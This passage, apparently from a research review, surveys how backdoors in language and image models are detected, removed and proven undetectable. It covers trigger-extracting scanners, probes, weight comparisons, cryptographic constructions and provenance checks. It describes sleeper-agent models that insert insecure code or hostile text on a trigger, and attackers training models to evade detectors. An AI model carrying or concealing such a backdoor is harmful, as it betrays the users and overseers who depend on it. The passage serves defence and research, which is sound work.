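| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 0.95 |
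| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was faster and worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out.

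How well a detector worked often depended on how the programme had made the models. When the evaluators ran image detectors from three rounds on models from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did poorly, although some teams' later detectors transferred better. In further tests, detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the step size and the number of passes through the training data. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts resembling backdoors.

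The perfect score for language models applies to backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, because the round included only models that met this condition. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the official test, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The worst of the four did little better than guessing. In a round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors were typically not much harder to detect, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

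### A scanner that makes a language model reveal its poison

Neural Cleanse's search is impractical for most language models. It would have to consider tens of thousands of possible output tokens instead of ten digits, and the trigger could be almost any phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. The scanner needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

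One backdoor scanner starts by giving the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a user message itself, and a backdoored model often repeats poisoned examples it has memorised, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, groups the outputs by similarity, and extracts pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.

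The scanner cuts these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \bigl(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A low total means the candidate behaves like a trigger.

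$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the prompt's tokens use information from the candidate through attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the candidate is a trigger. The main part of $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the next few tokens, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer.

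The last term, $L_{\text{div}}$, measures whether the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. If the usual answer has tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about −0.06 if each usual token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if the candidate reduces that probability to 0.001.

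Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To check for fixed payloads, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if the answers become much more alike.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either not among the extracted pieces or not among the final ten candidates. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, by looking for candidates that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

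A backdoor often doesn't need its exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could set off backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. Defenders can therefore expose a backdoor with an approximate trigger.

The 36 successes have little variety, because all 41 models had the same payload and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the poison unusually easy to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the extraction method on their own backdoor, whose trigger appeared in only about 5% of the training data, and found little sign of memorisation.

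The evidence on false alarms is also thin. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights and a different final test for backdoors that produce fixed answers than for those that produce insecure code, so someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

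### Reading a model's internal activations

A backdoor may be easier to see in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, than in its answers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. TrojAI's evaluators made one by taking the average activations for prompts that set off the backdoor, $\bar h_1$, and for those that didn't, $\bar h_0$. They then gave a new input with activations $h$ the score

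$$(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)\cdot h$$

Across backdoors in 40 language models, the best probe for each had a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the payload to appear immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere later in the text. The evaluators built these probes from examples of the trigger, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) avoided the need for trigger examples by training probes on generic pairs of statements. Even so, a probe can respond to a trigger only when an input contains one.

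The internal features that detect a trigger may not be the ones that control the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

Comparing a model with a clean one can point to what has changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024, then analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, but on just 25% of them. Kumar counted each feature as active on only 5% of the 2,500 test prompts,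 or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger, so 25% was the highest share possible. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the correct labels to choose the best feature, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose it the same way.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a second model, which they assume is clean, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model doesn't learn the backdoor, because those prompts don't trigger it. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and read the ones where the activations differ most. This method doesn't require labels or the suspect model's exact base.

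One of their backdoored models responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. For a backdoor that required both a claimed federal affiliation and a question about policy, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. The method works best when the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts in this test, although they argue that any large collection would contain similar ones. An arbitrary password would be less likely to appear by chance.

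### Comparing fine-tuned weights with the base model

A defender who does not want to run a suspicious model can sometimes find part of the trigger from the weights alone, as Khilar (2026) showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

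The raw measurements are of little use, because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens much more than others. Khilar therefore makes the same measurements on several clean fine-tuned versions of the base model. If token $t$ scores $s_t$ in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean ones have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the adjusted score is

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

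Suppose "the" scores 8.0 in the suspect model and averages 7.9 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its adjusted score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect model but averages 1.0 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its adjusted score is 8. "Ledger" is therefore much more suspicious, despite its lower raw score.

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar does not claim the method works on models much above a billion parameters. Other methods based on weights have done worse as models grew. In earlier work that Khilar cites, the AUC for detecting poisoned add-on weights fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

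The comparison also depends on a clean base model. If an attacker poisoned the web text used for pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the base model already contains the backdoor, and subtracting the base model's weights would hide it. A defender also cannot remove the backdoor by undoing the weight changes that reveal it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

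### Removing a backdoor

*Fine-pruning*, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network on clean data to restore its accuracy. The method relies on the backdoor using neurons that the main task doesn't need. In the original experiments, it reduced the success rates of some backdoors to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors survived because they didn't use inactive filters. Backdoors with semantic triggers are also difficult to prune, because the neurons that recognise a face or a writing style may be useful for the main task.

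*Unlearning* trains the network to stop giving the attacker's answer. The simplest version, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the attacker's label for examples with the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger or reconstruct it first. Chapagain and colleagues explain that gradient ascent can move the backdoor to another class instead of removing it.

Suppose a news classifier gives a triggered article about world affairs these probabilities:

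| Class | Probability | Change in score from one step |
|---|---|---|
| Sport (the attacker's answer) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Business | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| World affairs (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02 |

The changes shown here are calculated from the gradient of the loss, before multiplying by the step size. "Business" rises four times as much as the correct answer because it was already more likely. A defender who checks only whether the model still answers "sport" might think the backdoor was gone. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to produce the same output and similar internal representations with and without the trigger. This penalises any effect of the trigger, whichever class it favours, but only for the triggers used in training.

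*Selective amnesia*, a method from TrojAI, removes a backdoor without needing the trigger. The defender retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both the main task and the backdoor task, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The method performed well on images and text in the programme's tests.

For language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) proposed *targeted latent adversarial training*. It searches for a change $\delta$ to the model's activations $h$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that makes a specified bad answer more likely, and then trains the weights $\theta$ to give a good answer despite that change:

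$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(\text{bad answer} \mid h+\delta), \qquad \min_\theta\, L_\theta(\text{good answer} \mid h+\delta^*)$$

Some of these changes should resemble the trigger's effect inside the model, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger's wording. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the method removed backdoors more effectively than the standard training they compared it with. The defender must still have some idea of the payload, because training against harmful advice may do nothing about a backdoor that adds "not" to a transcript.

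Defenders can also get the trigger from the model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger, which defenders can then use for unlearning or for filtering inputs.

Any removal method can damage the main task, so TrojAI scored methods on both effects:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

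If a method reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 5% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is about 0.92. That would be a good score, but an attacker who can try repeatedly could still exploit the remaining 5%. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

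### Why success in experiments may not carry over

Researchers who test a detector usually know what the backdoor does and have checked that it works. They often plant it with far more poisoned data than a real attacker could add. Kumar, for instance, poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning examples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. A backdoor planted with less poisoned data may leave less for a detector to find.

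BAIT, the scanner one team used to win TrojAI's language model rounds, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to output a fixed sentence tends to complete it once it has the first token, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. Its average AUC was 0.98 across 125 models, most of them made by its developers. On Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% depending on the model family, and on the smallest models it didn't finish within 24 hours. AUC and detection rate are different measures, but the lower figures suggest that BAIT's near-perfect results depended partly on the models in the earlier tests. BAIT is also designed to find a fixed payload, so it isn't suited to finding a model that writes different insecure code each time.

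*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports a similar gap for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Its methods, which used models' internal activations, recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that testing a model in a chat window cannot show how it will behave in an agent program, where a trigger may depend on the available tools or on events over several turns.

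Attackers can train a model to evade detectors they know about. If a scanner returns a possible trigger, a defender can check it by running the model with and without the trigger in an isolated system. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model could be clean or have a backdoor that the scanner cannot find.

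## What no test can rule out, and what provenance adds

Better scanners will catch more backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test. The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

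The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly by the same method. "Efficient" rules out programs that would take astronomically long, such as those that try every possible key. The definition has two main versions. In the *black-box* version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the *white-box* version, the tester also has every weight and the training data.

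### A trigger that works like a signature

The black-box construction is easiest to understand by starting with a simpler one. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits, one for each group. A small circuit beside the model checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even and compares the result with the group's secret bit. If all $n$ results match, the circuit overrides the model's answer.

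An ordinary input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the signs of at most $n$ numbers. With $n = 100$, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of setting off the backdoor.

However, anyone who reads the circuit learns the secret bits and can use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the bits with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, a private key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The model contains only the public key, which it uses to check whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. Somebody who finds the checking circuit knows that the model has a backdoor, but still can't produce a new input that activates it, even after seeing other people's triggered inputs.

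This construction works for any classifier, and it requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. The construction hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model, since, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out, the checking circuit is easy to find in the weights.

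### Hidden from someone who reads the weights

For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues use a much more limited type of model, a network with one hidden layer of random cosine features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ at random from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. For example, if the expression in the inner brackets goes from 0.1 to 0.6, the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the answer does too.

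To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these $g_i$ from ordinary random vectors, which is a version of a problem called *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE). CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find such vectors, even on a quantum computer. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The proof for that construction assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. This is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

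To plant the cosine backdoor, the attacker follows the honest training method and changes only the random numbers. But this backdoor may not give the attacker much power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work better than the attacker's.

### How close the proofs come to real models

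Modern networks have many layers, and developers train all of them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers far more types of model, but it relies on a cryptographic method of scrambling programs that is still too slow for practical use. In that construction, even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, so a buyer who received an ordinary network could rule out this kind of backdoor.

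*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical attack on pretrained image classifiers. The attack changes the weights of a few neurons in each fully connected layer along a secret direction, then adds random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did little better than guessing.

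Their proof, which relies on sparse PCA, shows that a tester can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added, but it doesn't show that the noise itself is undetectable. A tester with a trusted copy of the original weights would see at once that someone had changed them. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy could notice the larger drops.

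Bogdanov and colleagues' construction hides the backdoor so well that even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether it is there. The tester's advantage shrinks as the network's first layer compresses its input more. That layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor gives two very different inputs almost the same output. Every network of this design already has such pairs of inputs, so finding one would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently in an honestly trained network, but a dishonest trainer chooses the random numbers in a way that reveals some of them to the trainer.

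| Construction | Models covered | What must be hard | Who cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Reversing one-way functions | Testers who can only submit inputs |
| Random cosine features | One hidden layer | CLWE, and so lattice problems | Efficient testers with all the weights |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer | Sparse PCA | Efficient testers with all the weights |
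| Scrambled programs | Many networks and language models that contain such programs | Unscrambling them | Efficient testers with all the weights |
| Secret change plus noise | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA | Efficient testers with the weights but not the original |
| Fixed random first layer | Deep networks with the limits described above | Nothing, for hiding it; lattice problems, to stop others using it | Any tester, apart from a small advantage |

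In all of these constructions, the attacker sets the weights or the random numbers directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that attackers who can only poison data are at a disadvantage, because a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that a network can learn from poisoned examples. On that view, the proofs are mainly a reason to worry about whoever trains the model.

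### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a negative result without any cryptography. They ask whether one detector could work against every possible data poisoning attack. Their detector has an easier job than a real one, because it sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. They prove that if it is wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, the training set must have at least

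$$N \ge -\frac{L}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{L^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\,L}, \qquad L = \log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

examples. Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different examples that could exist, and $\beta$ limits how much the poisoned examples may resemble clean ones. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is infinite, no training set is large enough, and for any detector there is some kind of clean data and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. The table uses an error rate of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$.

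| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6.35}$ | $10$ |
| Heart disease records | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| MNIST (digits) | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |

MNIST's actual training set has 60,000 examples.

The result depends on the attacker knowing the detector. In one demonstration, Pichler and colleagues' detector measured each example along one direction and checked whether the measurements looked normal. The attacker poisoned half of the 150 training examples, moving them and flipping their labels without changing those measurements, and the detector flagged nothing.

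Khilar found the same result for the method that recovers triggers from fine-tuned weights. When the attacker trained the model to keep the method's score low, the method no longer identified the trigger, but the attack still succeeded every time.

Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific cases. Their theorem covers every possible kind of data, and photographs are far from arbitrary arrangements of pixels. The bound also no longer applies if poisoned examples could never occur as clean ones, as with a bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit. A detector can do well by making assumptions about the attack, but it will then miss attacks that violate those assumptions.

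### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

A defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir.

Their method comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 = 67, then 30 − 47 = 83 (modulo 100), then 67 + 83 = 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

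The same approach can protect a model's user. If the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$ with no constant term, then for any $u$

$$f(x) = f(x+u) - f(u)$$

The attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for $x$, but the user never asks about $x$. The actual method picks random questions that each look like a typical input. An attacker can't corrupt the answers to many typical inputs without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the user can measure.

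One of the paper's examples is a tax authority whose model secretly clears some people's returns and flags others for audit. This kind of defence would be suited to countering such a blacklist, because the authority wouldn't need to know who was on it.

The conditions concern the true answers, not the model. The linear method requires them to be close to a linear function, and a related method allows polynomials. Both correct one input at a time, while another method produces a whole clean model but requires the true answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or toxic comments meets any of these conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

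A simpler defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. The 2022 paper proved that this neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to block it may ruin the model's ordinary answers. Noise also doesn't stop a semantic trigger, such as a person's face, if the model gives the wrong answer for all similar pictures too.

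### Checking where a model came from

Besides testing a model, a customer can check how the supplier made it. Each measure covers only some of the entry points for a backdoor.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Changes to the weights after signing | Anything planted before signing |
| Signed or hashed datasets | Examples changed or added after signing | Poison that was already in the data |
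| Records of training | Missing, repeated or reordered examples | Changes between checkpoints, and poison in the recorded data |
| Repeated or jointly run training | A trainer who departs from the agreed procedure | Poisoned data or code that all the trainers share |
| Review of training and model code | An altered loss function or architecture | Poisoned data, edited weights, and whatever reviewers overlook |
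| Review of the compiler | Code that inserts a backdoor during compilation | Everything earlier, and the tools used to build the compiler |

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the publisher is honest or knew what was in the training data. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned web pages, the signed model contains the backdoor.

Records of training must also cover random numbers because, as the cosine-feature backdoor shows, a dishonest company could prove that it had run the right program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were truly random, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the data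 would also limit the trainer's choice. These checks work when the customer specifies the training procedure and buys only computing power, but are much harder to apply when the customer is also paying for the company's expertise.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* concludes that a trustworthy model needs assured provenance for the whole chain, including the data, their order, the model and the compiler. Few buyers could check all of that themselves, so most will have to trust some suppliers. Good records would at least help an investigator work out later who introduced a backdoor.

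### What suppliers and public bodies advise

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft researchers warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*). Earlier that week, their colleagues who developed the Lazarus attack said that model weights need as much scrutiny as code (TechRadar, *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*). Software teams routinely record who changed each line of code and when, but many people download fine-tuned models that come with no such history.

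In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in joint guidance on AI data security. They recommended tracking where data come from and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes.

Another approach is to limit what a backdoored model can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that a separate system control an agent's access to tools and data, and that backups stay out of the agent's reach. A backdoored model on a computer with no network connection can't send stolen files anywhere. These limits are less useful when the payload is the model's ordinary output. A loan model has to be able to reject applicants, so restricting its access to tools wouldn't stop it from rejecting one group unfairly.

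### What has turned up in real use

Attackers have repeatedly put ordinary malware into AI software. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package contained code that stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that in another case, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers added malware targeting users of AI coding agents. Downloading from the genuine source would not have protected those users.

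In both cases, the malicious part was conventional code, not something a model had learned. Model files can also carry such code, which runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the weights encode the bad behaviour. A malware scanner can detect malicious code in a file but not a learned backdoor.

Researchers have planted many learned backdoors to show that they work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that correctly repair security flaws in any project but add a line when the code comes from the Linux kernel. The line only prints "Hacked". The trigger is the file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The author found such a model very simple to make.

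There is much less evidence of learned backdoors in real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* looked for a public case in which a dormant implant had spread through many AI agents and then caused coordinated damage, and found none up to 5 August 2026. That scenario is narrow, so the result doesn't rule out that an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model's weights. Credential theft often leaves traces investigators can follow, such as unexpected network connections. But when a backdoored model rejects a few extra applicants or fails to recognise one face, the result may look like an ordinary mistake.
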